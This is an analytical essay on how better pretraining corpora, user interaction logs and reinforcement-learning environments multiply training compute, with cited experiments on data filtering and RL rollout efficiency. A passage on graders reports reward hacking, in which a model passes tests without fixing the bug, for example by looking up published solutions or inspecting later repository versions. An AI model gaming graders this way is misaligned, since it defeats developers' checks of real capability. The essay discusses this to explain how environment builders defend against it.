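# Proprietary data, user feedback and training environments as multipliers on compute

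## What does it mean for data to multiply compute?

Training an AI model takes computation, which specialised chips supply, and data, which ranges from web pages to records of how people use a chatbot. Computation is much easier to measure than data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are physical objects with a few bottlenecks in their supply chain, and that engineers can state their speed and memory in standard units. Analysts therefore often treat an actor's compute share, its fraction of total AI computing capacity, as a rough sign of how much power it holds through AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on chips and models, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*,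 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that access to millions of chips will determine whether China has the most powerful models or only the United States and its allies do.

That reasoning works best if equal compute produces roughly equal models, and often it does not. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of the language model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its successor Chinchilla, which had 70 billion. Both used the same training compute, but Chinchilla's developers trained it on four times as much text, and it performed better. The gap is wider between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same training compute, yet Epoch AI notes in a February 2026 newsletter essay that the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many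 subjects.

If better data can open gaps like these between competitors, a table of chip holdings will misstate who has the stronger models.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads). A model with 10 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train.

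The compute multiplier of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Amodei gives the example of a $10 million training run that produces a model able to solve 40% of some set of coding tasks. With a multiplier of 2, a $5 million run would reach the same 40%. He writes that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally large ones of about 10. The improvements he cites are changes to the model's design and to the way it runs on hardware, but the definition applies equally to better data.

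On a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, models built by one recipe lie, in the simplest picture, on a rising line. A better recipe moves the line to the left, because each level of capability now needs less compute. At any fixed amount of compute the new line also stands higher. Researchers express this second reading as effective compute:

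effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. One follows the baseline recipe, so its multiplier is 1. The other has a corpus that gives it a multiplier of 3, so its model performs as well as one trained with the baseline recipe on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is its effective compute. It could instead match its competitor with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and keep the rest of its compute budget.

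*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates such a multiplier from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. Scores are expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. At equal compute, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher than those from the first. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is about 7.5, so the field's shared progress between those periods raised scores as much as multiplying compute by about 7.5.

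The same arithmetic gives each developer a factor relative to a reference group of small developers. DeepSeek's is 2.3 and Microsoft's is 60.5. These factors reflect everything a company does differently, including its data, fine-tuning methods, engineering and teacher models, so they don't isolate the effect of data. The statistical errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the estimates.

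Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, mainly because the training compute of the best model grew almost 5,000-fold over their sample. A company effect is small relative to that growth, but it matters more between competitors at a single date, whose compute differs much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and that of SpaceXAI, fifth in the table, at 0.62 million. That is a ratio of 2.8, counting chips that serve customers as well as chips that train models. A multiplier of 3 would be enough to reorder the top five companies, though it would do little for a start-up with a thousandth of their chips.

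### What the formula assumes

A multiplier compares two recipes, and the result can depend on the choice of baseline. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) imagine a series of Transformers, the network design behind current language models. Each has more compute than the last and uses a refinement called mixture-of-experts, which runs only part of the network for each token. The series' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, an older design, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. For a question about concentration, the useful baseline is the data that competitors have now, because every developer may share a large gain over the web text of 2019.

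The formula also needs a single measure of capability, and the result depends on which one is used. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on a general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a mathematics benchmark, the multiplier for shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11. A corpus full of code could well multiply compute a lot for programming and hardly at all for law.

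A compute multiplier can also change with scale. A single number describes the shift only if the old and new lines are parallel, and measured lines often are not. Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By contrast, *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that letting a model look up passages from its own training data while answering gave an average multiplier of 4.86 over five model sizes, but only 2.88 at the largest.

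A little algebra makes the point exact. Let the baseline line be a + b log C, where C is training compute, and the new line a′ + b′ log C. The multiplier f(C) is the factor by which the new recipe can cut C and still match the baseline, and it satisfies

log f(C) = (a′ − a)/b′ + (1 − b/b′) log C

If the slopes b and b′ are equal, the last term vanishes and the multiplier is constant. If the new slope is a quarter steeper, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute, which favours developers with the most chips. If the lines converge instead, small developers benefit more, and a data advantage that looks impressive in a small experiment may shrink to very little in a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has helped large developers more than small ones, but their models had fewer than 30 million parameters and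 they ran no experiments on datasets. Separate evidence is needed to show how much compute better text saves and whether the saving persists at scale.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, fits the formula even less well. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This moves the line far to the left, but a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot exceed the capability it reached with that run by using its own models as teachers. The usual count also leaves out the teacher's compute. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text, so part of that factor of 60.5 probably comes from larger models whose compute it leaves out.

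Training compute figures have the same gap wherever developers spend compute on making data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which studies how to stretch limited text by repeating or paraphrasing it, does not count the compute used to generate the paraphrases as training compute. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, recommends that open projects give 80% or more of their development compute to data work, citing reported efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times. Epoch AI finds that final training runs took only a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Two models with equal training compute may therefore come from developers with very different numbers of chips.

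### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model reads an enormous fixed collection of text, code or other data and learns to predict each next token. For years, most progress came from this stage. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Most published multipliers are for pretraining.

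Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it shapes what the pretrained model can do. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples of good answers. As *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains, fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining, which is to predict the next token in a fixed outside dataset.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is normally the last stage of training. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a test, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model therefore learns from on-policy data, which is data produced by the version being trained. RL has become a large part of training. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training accounted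 for 18 months of gains. Epoch AI cautions that companies publish too little about their post-training compute to fit a reliable trend. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models, which depend on this kind of RL, out of their main sample.

### Three kinds of data

Exclusive text, code and records are used mainly in pretraining. Meta, for example, lets anyone download Llama 3 but has not released its pretraining data. As a result, according to Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), outside researchers have had trouble telling whether the model's design or its data makes it adapt unusually easily to long documents.

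Developers use user interaction logs in post-training. The logs record what people asked a deployed model, what it did, and whether they accepted, edited or rejected the result. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function, keeps half of the suggestion and rewrites the other half. The assistant's developer can then use the flawed answer and its correction as an example for fine-tuning or to help train a grader.

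RL environments are the simulated settings in which a model acts during RL. A typical one contains a code repository with a known bug, an instruction to fix it and a set of tests to grade the result. Developers build environments themselves or buy them. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a data company that supplies Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. An environment contains tasks rather than finished text, so a developer has to use compute on attempts at those tasks before the environment yields anything to learn from.

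Proprietary data and training environments overlap as categories. A developer could add a bank's private code to a pretraining corpus or turn it into a repository for RL.

### Rivalry, exclusion and the trade between data and chips

Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it prevents another's. A chip running one company's training job cannot run another's at the same time, so compute shares add up to 100% and a larger share for one company means a smaller share for others. Data is non-rival. Ten developers can train on the same encyclopedia without any of them having less of it, so a "data share" has no comparable meaning.

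Non-rival goods can still be excludable, meaning their holder can keep others out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes data as partially excludable and perishable. Holders exclude others through secrecy, access controls and contracts. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), a study of how to value company data, treats an exclusive licence as making data rivalrous, and adds that a non-exclusive licence can lose value as the seller grants more of them. Strictly speaking, the data stays non-rival and only the advantage of having what competitors lack is scarce, which gives firms a reason to hoard. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) summarises the economists Jones and Tonetti's result that society gains most from broad access to data, but firms hold theirs back for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them.

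Chips are the reverse case, because one developer's use of a chip keeps others from using it, but chips are for sale. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. A developer short of chips can pay for more unless export controls prevent it, but it can't buy a competitor's user logs if the competitor won't part with them.

How much such a refusal matters depends on whether data and compute are substitutes, which can replace each other, or complements, where more of one raises the return on the other. The formula for effective compute allows for both, since doubling the multiplier can replace a doubling of compute and also doubles the value of each further FLOP. Which relation dominates depends on what is scarce. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well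 as fresh text. Within that range, a developer with spare compute can make up for a small corpus by repeating it. Further passes brought rapidly diminishing gains, and new data became more useful, while extra compute without new data became less useful.

Judging by their spending, companies seem to treat data and compute more as complements than as substitutes. Amodei observes that when training becomes more efficient, developers spend more on it, because a better model is worth so much to them. If chips can replace data, a developer with plenty of chips can use more compute to make up for lacking a competitor's exclusive data, and compute share remains a fair guide to capability. But if a strong model needs both, exclusive data is worth most to the developers that already have the chips, and their lead will be larger than you would expect from their compute share.

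## How much training compute does a better pretraining corpus save?

Gundlach and colleagues traced the sources of progress in pretraining, taking their figure for data from earlier literature. They add that newer corpora could matter more, and cite an experiment that Patel and Han published in September 2026.

Patel and Han paired seven model recipes with seven public corpora, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe fixes the network's design and the training settings. The oldest recipe is from GPT-2, and the newest is from OLMo 2, a fully open model by the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is filtered from scrapes of the whole web using much more sophisticated methods.

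Patel and Han used training budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between size and training tokens, since a smaller model leaves compute for more tokens. They compared the results on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use the usual measure, a model's error in predicting held-out text, because the training texts differed and some text is easier to predict.

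To get a compute multiplier from such runs, you plot score against compute for each corpus. You then find the smallest budget at which the 2025 corpus matches the score that the 2019 corpus reaches at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The multiplier is the ratio of the two budgets. The 2025 corpus needed only about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the multiplier for data was 12.0. Going from the oldest recipe to the newest gave a multiplier of 3.7.

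Patel and Han also scored all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at a single budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A sum of one term for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores, with interactions and noise accounting for the rest. So a good corpus helps an old recipe roughly as much as a new one.

Multiplying the two gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, but changing the recipe and corpus together gave a measured gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Score gains that add translate into compute savings that multiply only if the curves are straight and parallel. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with algorithms, where a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 gave a combined gain of 7.9. Multiplying a company's data advantage by its algorithmic advantage will probably overstate its effective compute.

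### What the factor of 12 leaves out

Patel and Han acknowledge that their experiment is small. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 million times the biggest budget in the experiment. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 10¹⁹ FLOP run trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that, so the factor of 12 comes almost entirely from the choice of text rather than the size of the later corpora.

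Small runs also understate the gains from better models. Much of the architecture work since 2019 went into keeping huge training runs stable and using hardware efficiently, and neither shows up as a compute saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including medical papers, program code, court opinions and patents, scored worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the test, since OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English and may measure very little knowledge of patents or code. (The Pile's multiplier also depends on extrapolation.) A company's excellent private archive of engineering records could score just as badly on this test.

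Most of the corpora are selections from the same free archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Patel and Han did not test text written by paid experts, synthetic text or newly acquired sources.

### How curation saves compute

A training run spends the same number of operations on a token of spam as on a token from a textbook. Filtering saves compute by removing text that teaches the model little. It usually begins with crude rules and ends with a classifier. Mohri and colleagues applied five standard filters to a random sample of Common Crawl, with these results:

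| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two occurrences of words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many duplicate lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these and some similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains of RefinedWeb after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

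DCLM-Baseline comes from DataComp-LM, a large 2024 comparison of pretraining datasets. Its quality classifier looks for pages that resemble two collections of good examples: answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and instructions paired with responses. DataComp-LM chose that pair by trying candidates and comparing their benchmark results.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which are common on the web, so that the model spends its compute on pages it has not seen. Mixing sets the proportions of different sources and, increasingly, their order. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes how Ai2 pretrained its Olmo 3 models in three phases. The first was a general phase on a large corpus, the second was a "midtraining" phase on targeted, high-quality data, and the third taught the models to handle long inputs.

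Rewriting uses a language model to paraphrase existing pages. In Nemotron-CC, a public corpus, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. Its makers rewrote the worst documents once and the best ones in five styles, which raises the share of good text without repeating it word for word. This matters because, in experiments by Hoyeon Chang and colleagues that Ai2 describes on its open Olmo models, exact repeats made a model memorise quickly but also forget faster, while paraphrases slowed the forgetting.

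The compute saved depends heavily on what one measures, as a larger set of experiments shows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by Mizrahi and colleagues, compares selection methods using more than 500 models, trained with about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP each. Its method explicitly selects documents that resemble benchmark questions, which most filters do implicitly. It maps benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into a common space, where texts with similar content lie close together, and ranks the documents by their closeness to the nearest question. A simple classifier then learns to recognise the top tenth and sorts the entire corpus.

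On the ten benchmarks it targeted, this selection needed 4.7 times less compute than the unfiltered pool, which had already been lightly cleaned. Compared with DCLM-Baseline's classifier, the multiplier was 1.8 on one pool of web text and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. These are averages, and the multiplier varied widely between benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over no filtering was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding.

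Some of the gain is specialisation. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected pages that resembled MMLU questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% on MMLU. When they selected for WinoGrande instead, the model scored 27.7% on MMLU, barely better than guessing among four answers. Selecting for all ten benchmarks at once avoided most of these losses, but the model scored 44.2% across 39 other benchmarks, against 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. Part of the factor of 12 gained since 2019 may also be a closer fit to the kinds of questions in benchmarks, because developers of corpora refine their filters by checking benchmark scores.

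Other comparisons suggest gains of a similar size. According to Gundlach and colleagues, DataComp-LM claimed a tenfold saving for DCLM-Baseline in 2024, while most earlier web datasets in that study lay within a factor of 3 of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. *TBDFiltering* (2026) tested a newer filter by training versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens. The filter clearly beat random sampling on eight tasks. It also beat the method behind FineWeb-Edu, which uses a language model to grade web pages, but the paper calls that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different models as graders.

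The evidence that rewriting helps by itself is weaker. Without further filtering, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.9% after training on Nemotron-CC and 63.3% after training on the rival pool, which contains no paraphrases. But Nemotron-CC's makers also removed duplicates more thoroughly, and Mizrahi and colleagues could not screen the corpus for leaked test questions because the usual check looks for matching strings of words and misses paraphrases.

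For a mid-sized run, good data selection seems to cut the training compute needed by a factor of about 5 compared with lightly cleaned web text, and about 2 compared with the best filters in public use. Both figures are for benchmarks that the data was selected to improve.

### Why the saving may shrink at scale

Strict filtering discards nearly all of the raw text, but large models need a lot of text to train on. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model should train on 20 trillion tokens. That would take more than five passes over the filtered text, and repetition does little harm only up to about four. Developers also train well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to serve. One projection by Mohri and colleagues uses DeepSeek V4's ratio of 600 tokens per parameter.

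Developers can respond by filtering less strictly as the compute budget grows. Goyal and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for models that link images and text. Mizrahi and colleagues found the same for language models, where it was best to keep the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% at 10²³ FLOP. The trend appeared even when models did not have to repeat data, so variety seems to help in itself.

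*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports a similar set of runs with a standard quality classifier, but found no clear trend in the best threshold after accounting for noise. Its authors suspect the results differ because the other study extrapolated from scaling runs that used less than 10²² FLOP.

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions with the filters in the table. They then trained models of different sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version for as long as training helped. A model with 15 million parameters did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better on the raw sample than on any of the filtered versions.

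They next added web documents with the words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original sample. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, got better with every amount of scrambled text except the largest. With that amount, the model was still improving when training stopped. A scrambled page about France still puts "France" and "Paris" near each other, and a big enough model can use that.

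A simple model explains why size matters. Suppose a linear predictor has rank *r*, meaning that it can represent at most *r* independent patterns, and the data contains several tasks whose inputs do not overlap. If σ₁, σ₂, … , σ_ρ are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, the best achievable error exceeds the unavoidable noise by

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²_ρ

A small model can't learn every pattern, so junk takes up capacity that the model could use for useful text. Once *r* reaches ρ, the sum is zero and the junk doesn't reduce accuracy, but training on it still uses compute.

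Filtering is still worthwhile today because raw text needs much more compute to overtake filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to a 240-trillion-token crawl and estimated that raw text would win at around 10³⁰ FLOP, which is some 2,000 times the largest current runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The estimate could be badly off because it extends results from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. Their experiments also didn't include mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text or changes to the data mix during training. A larger model also can't overcome text that is systematically false, although in a small check of exam topics, Common Crawl supported the right answer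 at least ten times as often as it contradicted it.

A 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues is some evidence on the other side. In it, pruning data the right way made performance improve faster with scale than the usual power law predicts. Gundlach and colleagues, who cite this result, add that the differences between most real datasets have been moderate.

On balance, I expect the compute multiplier from curation to be smaller for a frontier model than in these experiments, though probably still well above 1. That would make clever filtering most valuable to developers with few chips. A large developer can make up for a mediocre filter by buying more compute, but not as easily for a shortage of new text, so fresh sources should become more valuable as training runs grow.

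### Data against algorithms

Researchers disagree about how much of the past decade's progress came from data. Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large share of what people call algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI considers his the best case for that view. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, and he attributes the difference to Qwen3's larger and more closely targeted training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

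Millidge offers this mainly as a practitioner's judgement. He suggested checking it by training old and new architectures on old and new data, and Patel and Han later did essentially this. Epoch AI finds the case persuasive but incomplete. Some studies of released models that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. High spending is also weak evidence of a large gain, since a company might pay a billion dollars for a modest one if competitors were close behind.

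Gundlach and colleagues give a different explanation. An earlier study had estimated that training efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They can account for a factor of 3,360, including a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers and 3.7 from the better balance between model size and data used for Chinchilla. Both changes help more as compute grows, so on this account much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from using these two in larger training runs. Better data could explain part of the remaining factor of 6.5 between the two estimates, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements.

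The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions reach as far as 10²³. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two scaling slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two big changes still made up most of it each time.

A more basic objection is to the measure Gundlach and colleagues use, which is a model's error in predicting text from one fixed dataset. In a 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that better data mostly improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness, and may not improve prediction error at all. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks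 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He guesses that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8 and cheaper hardware by a factor of 6, and that better algorithms and engineering account for the rest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) agrees with Gundlach and colleagues on prediction error, and even suggests that they underrate mixture-of-experts. For performance on real tasks, it calls the role of scale-dependent algorithms deeply uncertain.

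Differences in design explain most of the conflict between the two experiments. Patel and Han begin in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and look for the best balance of model size and data for every recipe. Their design therefore excludes the gains from adopting the Transformer and from balancing size and data better, which dominate Gundlach and colleagues' account. For the accumulated smaller improvements to models, Patel and Han's 3.7 is not far from the 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues allow up to 2023.

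The two sides differ more on data. Gundlach and colleagues put its contribution at 3x or less, a figure they call highly uncertain. Patel and Han's estimate of 12x includes newer corpora and comes from benchmarks that reward good filtering. I think the evidence supports a limited version of Millidge's claim: since Transformers became standard, better text has probably raised small models' benchmark scores more than better architecture has. Nobody has run the same experiment on models near the frontier.

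### Public text and exclusive text

Patel and Han compared only public corpora, so the factor of 12 is available to every competitor, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the gap between two companies in 2026.

A curation method can give its developer an advantage if it is kept secret. Mizrahi and colleagues, some of whom did the work at Apple, published a method that beat the strongest public filters by factors of 1.8 to 2.8. Had they kept it secret, it would have given them roughly that advantage, at their scale and on their benchmarks.

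The evidence on exclusive text, such as licensed books or private code, is indirect. Mohri and colleagues found that large models gained even from scrambled pages, which came from documents outside the original sample. This suggests that new material is valuable to a developer who has used up the old. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier found that adding program code eased a shortage of ordinary text, though the code was public. The Pile's poor results suggest that specialised sources may not improve a general score, even if they help with specialised work.

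The amount of text also limits the effect. A licensed library of 200 billion tokens would be 1% of a 20-trillion-token run. Four passes would raise that to about 4%, and the developer could also add paraphrases or save the library for midtraining, where a small amount of good text makes up a larger share of the training data. The library would need to be far more useful per token than the web to raise a broad index much. A narrow skill that the web barely covers could improve considerably more.

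None of these experiments compares the same model trained with and without data that competitors lack. Patel and Han list the marginal value of new high-quality data among the questions they want answered. Byrnes reasons that expert data probably improves companies' best models, since they spend billions of dollars a year on it, but says he does not know by how much.

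## How do RL environments turn compute into capability?

Every attempt a model makes at an RL task uses compute, and many attempts contain nothing it can learn from. A developer with better environments gets more learning out of the same number of attempts, so environments can multiply compute much as a well-filtered corpus does.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a code repository. The model receives a prompt describing the bug, and the training system sets up eight identical copies of the repository. The model makes one attempt in each copy, and these eight attempts, called rollouts, form a group. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes.

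The grader then runs the repository's tests on each result and gives a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Say that two of the eight pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. This difference is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = score of the rollout − average score of its group

Finally, the training system updates the model's weights to make the tokens in the two successful rollouts more likely and the tokens in the six failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Many recipes also divide the advantages by their spread within the group and limit how far one update can move the model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind. Each step in their standard set-up covered 48 maths problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

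In this method every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A pass-or-fail grade on a transcript of 100,000 tokens therefore provides at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining the model is corrected on every token. Because the model can learn so little from each rollout, the developer's choice of tasks matters a great deal.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The task then contributes nothing to the update, and the compute spent on it produces no learning.

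With independent attempts, a pass rate of p and a group of n rollouts, the chance of a mixed group, which contains both successes and failures, is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt succeeds and that every attempt fails. With 64 rollouts, a task that the model solves 2% of the time gives a mixed group about 73% of the time, and a task that it solves 0.1% of the time gives one about 6% of the time. The first task needs 88 rollouts on average per useful group and the second needs about 1,030, so the harder task uses roughly twelve times the compute. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99.9% of the time uses as many rollouts per useful group as one that it solves 0.1% of the time.

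Larger groups do little for very hard tasks. A model with a success rate of p needs about 1/p attempts to succeed once, however the developer divides them into groups. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to study how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts between group size, problems and training steps. On 5,000 hard maths problems that the starting model solved at most about 6% of the time, groups of 512 gave lower final scores than smaller groups. The large groups used much of the compute on problems that the model kept failing, which left less for updates on problems it could solve.

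Each task's pass rate matters, because an average over many tasks can mislead. A set of 100 tasks with an average pass rate of 2% might consist of 98 impossible tasks and two trivial ones, in which case no group of attempts at the same task would include both successes and failures.

People who build environments use similar rules of thumb. For an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task with no successes may be impossible, so one founder would accept it only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another suggestion was to drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

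Difficulty also affects what the model learns. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,036 programming problems of a single difficulty level at a time. Easy problems produced quick early gains, but the model seemed to overfit to simple problems. It solved so few of the hard problems that it learned slowly. Training on medium problems produced overall results comparable to or better than training on easy ones, and better results on medium and hard test questions.

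Difficulty depends on the model, so a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. This is one reason interviewees wanted a range of difficulty, with some tasks that are hopeless at first but learnable later. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces environments that adjust difficulty automatically. Each contains a program that generates problems, and it moves to a harder level once the model solves 90% of the problems at its current level. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to sort lists. When the difficulty stayed low, the share of useful groups eventually fell to zero. When the difficulty ranged widely from the start, the share stayed above zero but was far lower than with automatic adjustment, and the model did worse on 50 kinds of problem it had never trained on.

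### Graders, shared skills and realistic software

Even a task with a useful pass rate does little good if its grader rewards the wrong behavior. The training update makes whatever scored well more likely, including a trick that passes the tests without fixing the bug, so compute used on such a task makes the model better at cheating. Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to this kind of reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. A model might look up a published solution or inspect later versions of the repository in which a programmer had already fixed the bug. The first version of a grader rarely prevents such tricks, and one founder said that preventing them takes many rounds of checking. Unit tests also usually cannot tell a well-designed program from a clumsy one, so solutions that pass without cheating can still differ in quality.

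One researcher also wanted tasks that draw on common skills, so that practice on one helps with the next.

Training environments can also differ from the real software. Many suppliers train models to use office software on copies of websites and applications, because the originals do not allow mass experiments. One researcher at an AI developer complained that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Learning to work around a copy's bugs does not help a model use the real product.

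Developers now automate some of the checking. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, treats each task as a problem, an environment and a way to verify the result. For tasks based on software projects, one agent first checks that the project runs in an isolated container and that a program can verify the work, then designs the task. Several other agents attempt it, and an independent agent examines their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between instructions and tests, and ways to cheat. Less than a year earlier, Zeng and colleagues found that leading language models could not reliably build environments without human help, and built all 400 of theirs by hand.

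### Work that is hard to replay

A grader is not always enough to make a task suitable for RL. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming, even though it is easy to check, for example, whether an online order went through. He argues that work must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always starts from the same state.

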